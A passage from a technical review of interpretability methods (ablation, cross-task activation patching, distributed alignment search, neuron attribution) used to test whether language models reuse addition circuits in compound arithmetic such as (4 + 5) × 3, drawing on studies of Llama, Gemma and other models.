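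Addition also gained the most consistency when the unit changed from neurons to features. The task circuit covered 41% of the features that mattered for each addition prompt, compared with 4% of the neurons. Features may therefore be a good unit for ablating one arithmetic task's circuit and testing another task. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the autoencoders missed up to 53% of the variation in some layers. Li and Subramani held this remainder fixed during the ablations, so any part of the addition mechanism in it stayed intact.

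None of the study's tasks required multiplication or several arithmetic steps, and no model had more than about four billion parameters. The study shows how unspecific ablations can be, but not whether compound arithmetic depends on the circuits for single operations.

### Removing one part of a compositional task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, had earlier used ablation to look for separate parts within a single compositional task. In one version of the task, a network receives four images, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network must pick the image that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the results, or it could compare the images with a learned template that never separates the two properties.

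To distinguish these possibilities, Lepori and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network on the combined rule and froze its weights.
2. They searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" while ignoring "contact".
3. They tested this set alone on images that broke only the "inside" part of the rule, and on images that broke only the "contact" part.
4. They put back the rest of the network, removed the set they had found, and repeated both tests.
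5. They repeated the search and the tests for "contact".

If the two checks are separate, the "inside" weights alone should do better on the "inside" images than on the "contact" images, and the network without those weights should do worse on the "inside" images. A network that uses a template instead should fail equally on both.

The sets of weights consistently did better on their own part of the rule, but the ablation results varied. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, removing the weights for "inside" impaired that check more than the check for the number of shapes, and removing the weights for number had the opposite effect, which is a double dissociation. When the rule combined number and contact, removing the weights for contact selectively impaired contact, but removing those for number had no reliable selective effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handles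 number more diffusely. Ablating only the weights for contact would not have revealed this asymmetry.

They also included networks with random weights as a control. This matters because searching for a useful subset of weights is a kind of training, so the search might create a specialised part that the original network never used as such. The results differed significantly from those in random networks for two kinds of grammatical agreement in BERT-Small, a small language model, but not for the inside-and-contact rule in ResNet-50. The team also chose the search settings that produced the most selective damage on validation data, so the experiments show that a search can find separable parts, not that every good circuit for the task has them.

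A network could plausibly use separate parts for addition and multiplication too. Lepori and colleagues cite an experiment by Csordás and colleagues in which a network trained on both operations developed a different subnetwork for each. The same work found that subnetworks for one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions, so a network that separates operations may still be unable to combine them flexibly.

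The design must change for (4 + 5) × 3 because a network needs the sum before it can multiply, whereas it can check "inside" and "contact" independently. Removing the adder should ruin the answer even if the multiplier is intact. Researchers could instead keep the form of the compound problem and make one operation trivial. The problem (4 + 5) × 1 mainly requires addition, and (9 + 0) × 3 mainly requires multiplication. Removing the addition-only components should harm the first much more than the second, and removing the multiplication-only components should do the reverse. The prompts would have the same length and operators, so differences in form could not explain the result. The main risk is that models may have special shortcuts for multiplying by 1 and adding 0.

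### Off-by-one addition

The closest existing example of removing one step and keeping the other uses a two-step arithmetic task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models worked examples with sums that were too large by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3 =. To answer 7, a model has to infer from the examples that it should add 1 to the usual sum.

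In Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, they traced this behaviour with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect only chosen later components. They found three groups of attention heads:

- Eight "previous token" heads act at the answers in the worked examples and attend to the equals sign just before. Ye and colleagues think these heads register that the answer differs from the expected sum.
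- Six "function induction" heads, in layers 25 to 39, act at the last equals sign. They attend to the answers in the examples and write the +1 into the residual stream.
- Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers seem to weigh the ordinary answer against the shifted one, though their exact role remains unclear.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from a run on correct sums. On single-digit problems with 16 worked examples, the full model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After the replacement, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero or to their mean had the same effect, so the model can evidently compute 3 + 3 without them. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

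The team tested the same heads on four other tasks with a base step and a shift: adding 2 to a sum, moving a multiple-choice answer to the next letter, replacing a letter with the one two places later in the alphabet, and adding in base 8. In all four, removing the heads sharply reduced accuracy on the shifted task and increased the number of ordinary answers. The models seem to use these heads to shift both numbers and letters. Some correct answers remained on the multiple-choice and alphabet tasks, so other components must contribute there.

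The base-8 result is limited evidence because there was little successful base-8 addition to disrupt. The correct answer to 13 + 35 in base 8 is 50, while the ordinary base-10 sum is 48. In a test of 300 problems, the model without the six heads always gave a base-10 sum, but even the full model made the right adjustment in only 14% to 16% of the cases that needed one.

Other models had similar heads, in varying numbers. In Llama-3-8B, Ye and colleagues found three, in layers 23 and 26, and removing them also made the model give ordinary sums instead of off-by-one answers. The three groups of heads in Gemma-2 9B together recovered 78.4% of the effect of the off-by-one examples, so the known circuit is incomplete.

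The experiment shows that the second addition depends on heads that the first does not need, which fits the depth constraint. However, Ye and colleagues did not map the MLP blocks in detail, and they suggest that later blocks may carry out the +1 that the heads signal. Some of those blocks may also take part in ordinary addition. The model also has to infer the second step in this task, whereas (4 + 5) × 3 states it.

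Removing the +1 while keeping 3 + 3 is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be removing the first addition while keeping the +1, but the team did not ablate the addition circuit. Instead, they tested the +1 on a prompt with no addition, "2 = 2, 3 =", by adding the stored outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to the residual stream. Their combined effect favoured 4 over 3, so the components that supply the second step can work on a number read directly from the prompt.

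## Patching activations from one arithmetic task into another

Ablation can show that a model needs certain components to solve (4 + 5) × 3, but a damaged model can go wrong in many ways. Cross-task activation patching lets researchers test a more exact prediction. They copy the activations that represent 8 when the model solves 2 + 6 = into the place where it should represent 9 when solving (4 + 5) × 3 =. They then check whether the model answers 24, which general damage would rarely cause.

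### Predicting the wrong answer

The run on 2 + 6 = that supplies the activation is the donor run, and the run on (4 + 5) × 3 = that receives it is the recipient run. Different answers point to different explanations:

| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 24 | The model multiplied the donor's sum by 3 |
| 8 | The patch carried a finished answer to the output |
| 27 | The patch had no effect |
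| 72 | The 8 replaced the 3 instead of the 9 |
| 36 or 39 | The 8 replaced the 5 or the 4 |
| 11 | The model added 3 to the 8 |
| Any other number | The patch disrupted the calculation |

Neither problem's answer is 24, so to reach it the model has to combine the 8 from one run with the 3 and the multiplication sign from the other. To find out which multiplication circuit the model used, researchers could repeat the patch with the multiplication-only neurons ablated. If the 24s disappear, the usual circuit probably produced them.

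The recipient run could also reach 24 if the donor's activation contained the 2 and the 6 separately, because it might add them itself. A subtraction donor such as 11 − 3 = 8 helps to distinguish the two cases. The answer is again 24 if the activation contains the result, but (11 + 3) × 3 = 42 if it contains only the operands and the recipient run adds them.

### Choosing donors

For a recipient $(a+b) \times c$ with inner sum $s = a + b$, and a donor with result $s'$, the main predictions are $s'c$ for chaining, $s'$ for copying and $sc$ for no effect. A donor is useful only if these three numbers differ:

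- With $c = 1$, chaining and copying both give $s'$.
- With $s' = s$ or $c = 0$, chaining and no effect give the same answer.
- With $s' = sc$, copying looks like no effect. The donor 20 + 7, for example, would leave the answer at 27.

If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first digit doesn't distinguish 24 from 27. Researchers can score the whole answer or choose a donor such as 1 + 4, for which the predictions of 15, 5 and 27 all begin with different digits.

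They should also vary the multiplier. Patching in the same 8 should change the model's answer to (4 + 5) × 2 from 18 to 16, and its answer to (4 + 5) × 4 from 36 to 32. If the model answers 24 every time, the patch is making one particular number more likely, and the model isn't multiplying.

A donor with the same sum, such as 3 + 6, serves as a control. The patch still moves activations from one task to the other, but the answer should remain 27, so any errors come from the transfer itself. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control when it patches between two versions of a model from different stages of training. It measures each effect relative to a transfer in which both versions receive the same input.

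Counting exact answers also avoids a problem with finer measures. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one metric exaggerated the differences between layers in arithmetic experiments on GPT-J because it divided by a small number.

### Which layers and positions to sweep

The 8 and the 9 may form at different layers or token positions. In Llama-3-8B, the answer to 2 + 6 = forms at the = sign, in the layers after the heads in layers 15 and 16 have moved the operands there. The 9 in (4 + 5) × 3 = could form there too, or earlier, at the 5 or the closing bracket. If it forms early, the multiplication circuit may read it at a layer where the donor run has not yet produced its 8. A thorough sweep therefore varies the source layer, the destination layer and the token position in the recipient prompt.

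With 32 layers and eight tokens, there are 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 combinations for each pair of problems. Researchers can start with a coarser search that uses every fourth layer, which leaves 512 combinations. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), which studies arithmetic with written-out steps, patches blocks of four layers and one equation at a time. With so many attempts, a few patches will produce 24 by chance, so researchers should choose the best sites on one set of problems and report results on another.

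The last token position is a good place to start patching. According to an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, much of the relevant computation often happens there, after earlier layers have fetched information from other tokens.

But by the time the vector at the last position contains the 9, it probably also contains the 3 and the instruction to multiply, so patching the whole vector overwrites all three. The model is then likely to answer 8 even if it normally chains the two operations. Yan's experiments on single additions illustrate this risk, since replacing this vector at layer 17 or later always made Llama-3 give the other problem's answer.

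### Patching in both directions

Researchers can also reverse the experiment by patching activations from (4 + 5) × 3 = into 2 + 6 =. The model should answer 9 if the compound run contains a 9 in the format of an ordinary sum, 27 if the patch carries the finished answer, and 8 if the patch has no effect.

Patching the 8 into the compound problem tests whether the later steps can use the adder's output, but the model might be able to use a sum that it does not normally compute. The reverse patch tests whether the compound run computes such a sum on its own. Even if this patch produces a 9, the multiplication might not use that sum. Success in both directions is therefore much better evidence of reuse than success in either one alone.

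### Distributed alignment search

To replace the 9 without also overwriting the 3, researchers need to know which part of the vector holds the sum. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way to find it. The method, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a small set of directions in the vector, called a subspace, and changes the vector only along those directions:

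$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the recipient's vector, $h_c$ is the donor's vector, and the columns of $R$ are the chosen directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The product $R^\top h_o$ is the part of the recipient's vector that lies in the subspace. The formula replaces this part with the donor's.

Suppose the vector had only two entries, the sum and the multiplier. The recipient's vector for (4 + 5) × 3 would be (9, 3), and the donor's vector for 2 + 6 might be (8, 0). Replacing the whole vector would give (8, 0) and lose the 3. With the single direction $R = (1, 0)^\top$, the formula gives (9, 3) + (1, 0) × (8 − 9) = (8, 3), from which the model can compute 8 × 3 = 24.

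In a real model, the sum does not have an entry of its own, so DAS has to learn the directions:

1. Write down a causal model, which is a hypothesis about the steps. Here it is $S = A + B$ and $Y = S \times C$.
2. Take two problems, such as (4 + 5) × 3 as the recipient and (2 + 6) × 5 as the donor. Replacing $S$ in the causal model predicts 8 × 3 = 24.
3. Apply the patch with some starting $R$, and compare the language model's output with 24.
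4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make 24 more likely, keeping the language model's own weights fixed, and repeat with many pairs.
5. Test $R$ on pairs that played no part in the training.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short. For $N$ pairs of recipients $o_i$ and donors $c_i$, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{language model's answer after the patch} = \text{causal model's answer after replacing } S\,\big]$$

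The term in brackets is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the score reduces to ordinary accuracy if the donor and recipient are always the same problem.

DAS trains directions to produce the predicted answers, so learned subspaces can create false agreement, and a high score on one task is weaker evidence than the same score from an ordinary patch. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes that researchers using DAS assume that a well-fitting alignment is sufficient evidence for the causal model. A good safeguard is to learn a subspace for each task separately and then patch between the tasks without further training, so that neither subspace is trained directly to produce the cross-task answer.

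### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues used this safeguard in the most complete cross-task experiment on arithmetic in a pretrained model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The model could answer by moving six places around a circle of 12 months. It could also use ordinary addition as part of a compound calculation, by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and wrapping 14 around to 2, which is February.

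The model's errors already suggest the second method. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. If the model were moving around a circle, crossing from December to January should not make a question harder.

To find out where the calculation happens, the team learned three subspaces at the last position, separately for each task. One was for the first operand or the starting month, day or hour, another for the number to add, and a third for the result. They used only problems the model answered correctly, training on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and testing on 512. The table gives the interchange accuracies, in percent, just before and just after the MLP block in layer 18.

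| Task | Starting value, before | Number to add, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Before this block, the team could usually change one input to a month question and leave the other intact. After the block, interchange accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and the result became available. The block therefore seems to combine the inputs in all four tasks. The two operands were harder to separate in plain addition.

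Blocks in a shared location could still compute different things, and the results 14 and February could be represented in different formats. Feucht and colleagues therefore patched activations between the tasks. For each patch, they combined the two tasks' result subspaces, which for months and addition gave at most 24 directions out of 4,096.

#### From sums to months

Suppose the donor prompt is "6 + 8 =" and the recipient prompt is a question about which month comes two months after April. If later layers convert an ordinary sum into a month, the model should answer "February". If the patch contains a finished answer, the model should output "14", and if the patch has no effect, the model should answer "June".

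After patching at layer 18, the model gave the predicted month, weekday or hour in at least 40% of cases. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time for months and 14% for weekdays. For months, the model's success rate was close to its normal accuracy on questions with similar sums. The model did not output the donor's number in the month and weekday tasks. Copying is harder to rule out for hours because the answers are numbers.

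#### From months to sums

The team also patched activations in the other direction, from month questions into ordinary addition problems. A patch from "six months after August" should make the model output 14 (8 + 6), not 2 or "February". The model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never output a month.

This figure counts as successes the cases where 114 became the top answer instead of 14. The patch for 14 unexpectedly raised the probability of both numbers. The team suggests that the patch may leave the hundreds digit undetermined because the model never needs one for months.

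Month questions with the same answer but different sums also produced different numbers when patched into the addition task. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both give March, since 15 wraps around to 3, but their patches produced different outputs. Training the month subspace required only the right month, so it did not directly reward keeping 3 and 15 apart. The different outputs make it unlikely that the subspace contained only the finished answer.

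Feucht and colleagues also patched from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly. In 63% of these patches, the addition run produced the correct sum. For example, it could output 30 for "twenty months after October" even though the model had named the wrong month. In many of these cases, the model had evidently added correctly but failed to wrap the sum around the 12-month cycle.

On the hour questions, patches from the middle layers carried the sum before wrapping, while patches from later layers carried the resulting hour. A team that tested only the later layers could have concluded that the model never forms the sum.

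Weekdays fit less well. If Monday is 1, the numbers the model produced in the addition task were too high by 4, as if it counted Monday as 5. The team used this shift to predict the results in the opposite direction, and it worked reasonably well. But in a later experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The weekday results are weaker evidence than the month results because the team had to fit part of the prediction to the data.

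### Steering with probes trained on addition

The team also tested whether the month questions use the same circular number features as ordinary addition. They trained probes on sums to find the circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used the directions these probes found to change the model's answers to the month questions.

The sum in "four months after March" is 7. To change it to 6, the team moved the activation on each circle to the angle for 6, which is $2\pi \times 6 / T$ for a circle of period $T$. On the circle of period 10, this is a turn from 252 to 216 degrees. The model should then answer "June" instead of "July". Averaged over all prompts, this kind of steering moved probability towards the intended answer in all four tasks.

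The team didn't train the probes on month questions, so this is good evidence for a shared format. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Results for individual prompts were also uneven, and steering largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where some of the team work, calls the story compelling but incomplete for this reason. Other features at layer 18, or calculations in later layers, may also affect the answer.

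The team also looked for a circular representation of the 12 months. They could read one at the position of the month's name in the question, but at the last position they couldn't do so reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the result became available. The model therefore seems to add in the format of ordinary numbers and then convert the result back to the circle of months.

### Twenty-eight addition neurons

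To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output in layer 18 lies in a task's result subspace. If $d_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream, the score is

$$\omega(d_i) = \frac{\lVert R^\top d_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to the subspace. The team chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye. For addition, 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in the layer. The same cutoff gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. Apart from one hours neuron, all of these were among the 28 for addition.

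The team then set the 28 neurons to zero. In a separate test, they kept the 28 and set every other MLP neuron in layer 18 to zero. All other layers worked normally. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Full model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Months, adding 13 to 24 | 65 | 24 | 71 | 8 |
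| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |

Removing the 28 neurons did far more damage than removing all the others in the layer, so the number of neurons removed cannot explain the result. But the model still answered half of the hour questions without them, so other components can partly compensate for their loss. The list of 28 is probably incomplete even within layer 18. When the team kept only these neurons, most of the new errors in addition involved large operands, and neurons with long periods may have fallen below the cutoff.

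The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle of one period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the period-5 and period-10 groups both point to 2 on their circles. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the incoming vector. In one period-5 neuron, one reading responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number to add has remainder 1 after division by 5. Both respond strongly to "six hours after 15:00", where the sum, 21, also has remainder 1.

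Another pair of neurons tracks whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one. The pair seems to help the model distinguish neighbouring sums, which are close together on the larger circles.

The neurons had similar firing patterns in all four tasks. Combined with the patching results, this is strong evidence of functional reuse, because the same neurons take part and produce the same kind of sum. However, 17 of the 28 neurons read their inputs differently in the hour questions, using one reading mainly for the hour and the other mainly for the number to add. In plain addition, both readings responded to both operands.

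### From months to multiplication

The experiment covers only one model and only questions that require addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test "four months before July", which needs subtraction. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February, so the experiment provides good evidence for the adder but little about this second step.

The model may have no single-operation circuit to reuse in that step. Llama-3.1-8B did badly on prompts that asked directly for remainders, such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", but did better on the equivalent questions about months, days and hours. The wrapping may depend on something the model learned specifically for calendars and clocks.

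The most useful finding for (4 + 5) × 3 is that the model adds at the last position in layer 18, and later layers then transform the result without moving it to another position. This makes it more plausible that a model could compute 9 in layer 18 and multiply it in later MLP blocks, but month questions cannot test whether those blocks contain a multiplier that can use the adder's output format.

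Models may also differ in how they represent numbers. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) used DAS to find a subspace for addition and subtraction in Gemma4-12B-it. Half of the subspace's directions, chosen to match the circular features as closely as possible, recovered only 23% of the full subspace's effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with circles might therefore fail in Gemma even if it uses the same adder across tasks.

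Juan and colleagues also tested whether addition and subtraction store their results in the same directions. They learned a 22-dimensional subspace on one operation and used it to exchange results between two problems of the other. To score this, they set a random subspace at 0 and the subspace learned on the second operation at 100%. Subspaces from the other operation averaged 77.3%. (Transfer between text and images was weaker.)

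This test transfers less between tasks than the experiment with months, because both vectors come from subtraction problems and only the subspace that determines which part to exchange was learned on addition. The team also took the change in the vector from one sum to another, adjusted it with a fitted rotation and change of scale, and applied it to a subtraction problem. This scored 82.8%. Both results suggest that the model represents sums and differences in similar formats, which supports using 11 − 3 as a donor. But the team intervened in layer 43 of 48, when the model had nearly finished computing the answer, so the similarity does not show that the same components add and subtract.

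### The missing test on (a + b) × c

No published experiment appears to have patched the result of a single operation into an expression such as (4 + 5) × 3 in a pretrained model and checked for the recomputed answer. Several experiments are similar, but their donors or scoring rules cannot distinguish recomputing from copying.

In the nearest experiment, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched from 2(x + 10) into 2(x + 100) in Llama 3 (3B). They took the vector from the place where the donor's intermediate value was most readable and inserted it at layer 18. Because both problems end with doubling, copying the donor's final answer and recomputing from its intermediate value would give the same result. A donor of the form 3(x + 10) would separate the two explanations, because with x = 5 copying would give 45 and recomputing would give 30. The single operation 5 + 10 = would also separate them, because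 copying would give 15 and recomputing would give 30.

The expressions made of zeros that Li and colleagues use have a similar problem. If they insert a vector that contains 4 into 0 + (0 − 0), the model can output 4 by copying it or by computing 0 + 4. The method is a good way to read the value, which was their aim, but it cannot show that a further operation uses that value.

The experiment on written-out steps in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* uses suitable problems but tests for a different result. One example patches activations from A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4 into A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3. If only the donor's value of B is transferred, the recomputed answer is 2 + 6 = 8, but the experiment tests for the donor's answer, 7. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches activations from a written-out solution into an attempt to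 answer the same question directly. Because the question is the same, this design does not predict a distinctive wrong answer.

The methods for a direct test already exist, and Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural model to start with:

1. Learn a subspace for the result of a + b =, at the last position after the MLP block in layer 18.
2. Learn another subspace for the inner sum of (a + b) × c, using only compound problems, and repeat this at every layer and position.
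3. Patch the 8 from 2 + 6 into (4 + 5) × 3 within the two subspaces combined, and do the same with many new problems. Count how often the model recomputes the answer, copies the donor's answer or keeps its own.
4. Patch from the compound problems into the single additions, and count how often the inner sum appears.
5. Repeat both patches with random subspaces of the same size and with donors that have the same sum as the recipient.

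If step 2 fails everywhere, the model may compute the answer directly or store the sum in a form that a small linear subspace cannot capture. If step 2 succeeds but the patches in step 3 fail, the model forms an inner sum that its later computation uses, but probably in a different format from its ordinary sums. The rotation that Juan and colleagues fitted between operations could then show how much the two formats differ.

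## Neurons and features shared across arithmetic tasks

Replacing the intermediate sum 9 with 8 in (4 + 5) × 3 can show that a model uses an ordinary sum there, but it does not identify the neurons that supply the sum. In shared-feature attribution, researchers score each neuron or learned feature by its effect on the answer in each task. They then check whether the same neurons or features score highly in both tasks and whether they respond to the same inputs.

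The usual score for unit $i$ comes from attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the unit's activation $a_i$ by the answer's sensitivity to that change:

$$s_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $x'$ is a contrasting problem, and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the answer to $x$ over the answer to $x'$.

A high score in both tasks leaves open how much the tasks have in common:

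- **A shared unit** affects the answer in both tasks. It might fire for odd sums in 4 + 5 and for answers above 20 in (4 + 5) × 3.
- **A shared unit with the same response pattern** fires for the same property of the same variable. It might fire whenever a + b leaves remainder 4 on division by 5, whether or not a multiplication follows.
- **A shared unit with the same downstream effect** also influences later components in the same way, for example by raising the logits of all answers with that remainder.

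Locational reuse requires only that the two tasks share a unit, while functional reuse of the adder also requires that the unit have the same response pattern in both. If the model chains the two operations, the unit's downstream effect should differ between tasks. In 4 + 5, a shared neuron helps produce the output 9, but in (4 + 5) × 3, later layers should multiply the 9 by 3. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so the difference has to come from how later layers use what it writes.

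Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons and features are much more specific to a task than circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, so neurons and features suit this comparison.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons when a problem comes as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. For each format and each of the four operations, they took problems that the model solved and ranked its MLP neurons at the last position. In Llama-3-8B, they did this from layer 16 on. The ranking had two stages:

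1. Attribution patching estimated every neuron's effect, and the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons in each layer went on to the next stage.
2. Real activation patching measured the effect of each of these candidates and set the final order.

Naganna and colleagues then took the top $k$ neurons per layer in each format and calculated the IoU of the three lists. The overlap peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer. They conclude that the formats share a compact core, because a large pool of general-purpose neurons should have made the overlap keep rising. The fall is harder to interpret, since neurons far down the list have little effect and their order may depend mostly on noise rather than on the format.

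Ablations confirmed that the shared neurons matter. When the team kept only these neurons in the late layers and set the other MLP neurons there to their means, keeping roughly 100 to 500 per layer brought faithfulness on addition and subtraction close to the full model's. Faithfulness on multiplication and division rose more slowly as more neurons were kept. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while removing random neurons had little effect.

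The models often solved a problem in one format but not in another. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues ran a problem in a format where the model succeeded, stored the shared neurons' activations at the last position, and copied them into a run of the same problem in a format where it failed. The table shows how many of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers in symbols this corrected. It also shows how many shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats when sorted by the procedure of Nikankin and colleagues.

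| Operation | Corrected with activations from code | Corrected with activations from word problems | Same heuristic types in all formats | Same types by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | Over 97% | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | Variable | About 90% | 24.8% | 2.1% |

For addition and subtraction, about 50 neurons per layer were enough. For division with activations from code, the success rate fell as the team copied more neurons. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing in any condition.

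Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The random control shows that the shared neurons matter more than randomly chosen ones. But these neurons are in the layers that write the answer, and the donor run and the patched run have the same correct answer, so the patch may simply have copied the answer across. A separate circuit could have produced the original mistake, and the patched neurons could then have overridden its output. The study also used donors with different operands, and counting how often the model gives the donor's answer in those cases could help distinguish the two explanations.

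The last two columns of the table show that a unit can be shared between formats but respond differently in each. Even for addition, almost half of the shared neurons changed at least one heuristic type between formats, and for multiplication four in five did. Many of these changes may be small, since a neuron can have several types. The average overlap between a multiplication neuron's types in two formats was 0.76, but randomly reassigned types gave 0.57.

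### Predicting success from circuit loading

Averages over many problems can hide a mixture of methods, so *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) measured circuit use separately for each problem. It tested 13 models on 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

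Each problem $x$, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two", had a counterpart $x'$ with the opposite signs, "forty-four minus twenty-two". The team recorded the model's own answers to both, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$, whether or not they were right. For any input $z$, the model's preference between these answers is

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

They rescaled this preference so that it is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the counterpart:

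$$M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

With this $M$, they calculated the attribution score $s_i$ of every MLP neuron at the last position. The numeric circuit $S$ is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits. A problem's loading on that circuit is the sum of the scores that these neurons get on that problem:

$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} s_i(x)$$

The loading is high if the neurons the model uses for 44 + 22 also drive its answer to "forty-four plus twenty-two". The score is based on the model's own answers, so it is meaningful even for formats in which the model is usually wrong.

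In most combinations of model and language, problems the model solved had higher loadings than problems it got wrong. The median correlation between loading and success was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The model almost always failed when the loading was low, but it could still fail when the loading was high. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading predicted success at least as well as probes trained on thousands of problems. The model's uncertainty about its next token was a slightly better predictor in English and a clearly better one in Spanish and Italian.

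Whole circuits showed the same trend. On average, the numeric circuit had an IoU of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish one and 0.069 with the Italian one. Two random 1% circuits would have an IoU of about 0.005, so all three values are well above chance. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were better at arithmetic in English (r = 0.75).

Because the scores are estimates, de Varda and colleagues checked them by patching activations. They ran each model on the counterpart, set the neurons in the numeric circuit to their activations on the original problem, and measured how much of the original preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the amount that returned correlated positively with whether the model had solved the problem. The correlation was much stronger than for equal numbers of random neurons from the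 same layers.

When de Varda and colleagues gave each format the same share of correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from any format predicted success in every other, so the numeric circuit was not special. This is the expected result if all four formats use a common set of neurons to different degrees. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show what those neurons compute. Their contrast also keeps the operands the same, so neurons that only read the operands should score close to zero.

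### From formats to operations

Both studies vary how a problem is written but keep the calculation the same, so neither shows whether the neurons used for 4 + 5 are also used in (4 + 5) × 3. De Varda and colleagues included equal numbers of two-number and three-number sums but pooled them. Finding a separate circuit for each type would be an easy first step, though it would not involve multiplication.

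The same measures can test the compound problem. Researchers would first find the neurons that matter for problems like 4 + 5 but not 9 × 3, and those that matter for 9 × 3 but not 4 + 5. They would then calculate the loading of (4 + 5) × 3 on each set, using two different contrasts. If the model chains its usual circuits, the results should be:

| Contrast | What changes | Loading on addition neurons | Loading on multiplication neurons |
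|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 6) × 3 = 24 | The sum and the answer | High | High |
| (4 + 5) × 2 = 18 | The multiplier and the answer | Near zero | High |

Changing the multiplier in (4 + 5) × 3 leaves the sum at 9, so the activations of neurons that compute the sum should not change. If the loading on the addition neurons is still high, they are probably responding to the final answer. For example, a neuron that fires for results ending in 7 could be on the addition list because it helps with 3 + 4, and fire here because the answer is 27. If the model has a second multiplication circuit, the loading on the usual multiplication neurons should be low with both contrasts. If it computes the answer directly, the loading on the addition neurons should be low with both.

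One can check the response pattern directly by recording each addition neuron's activation for every pair a and b, first in a + b and then in (a + b) × c with several values of c. If a neuron tracks the inner sum, its activations in the two expressions should match closely for every value of c. Feucht and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their 28 addition neurons fire in similar ways for sums and for questions about months.

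Researchers could also adapt the activation transfer by copying the addition neurons' activations from a run where the model solves 4 + 5 into a run where it fails on (4 + 5) × 3. The model should output 27 if the patch repairs the inner sum, or 9 if the patch supplies the final answer.

### Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

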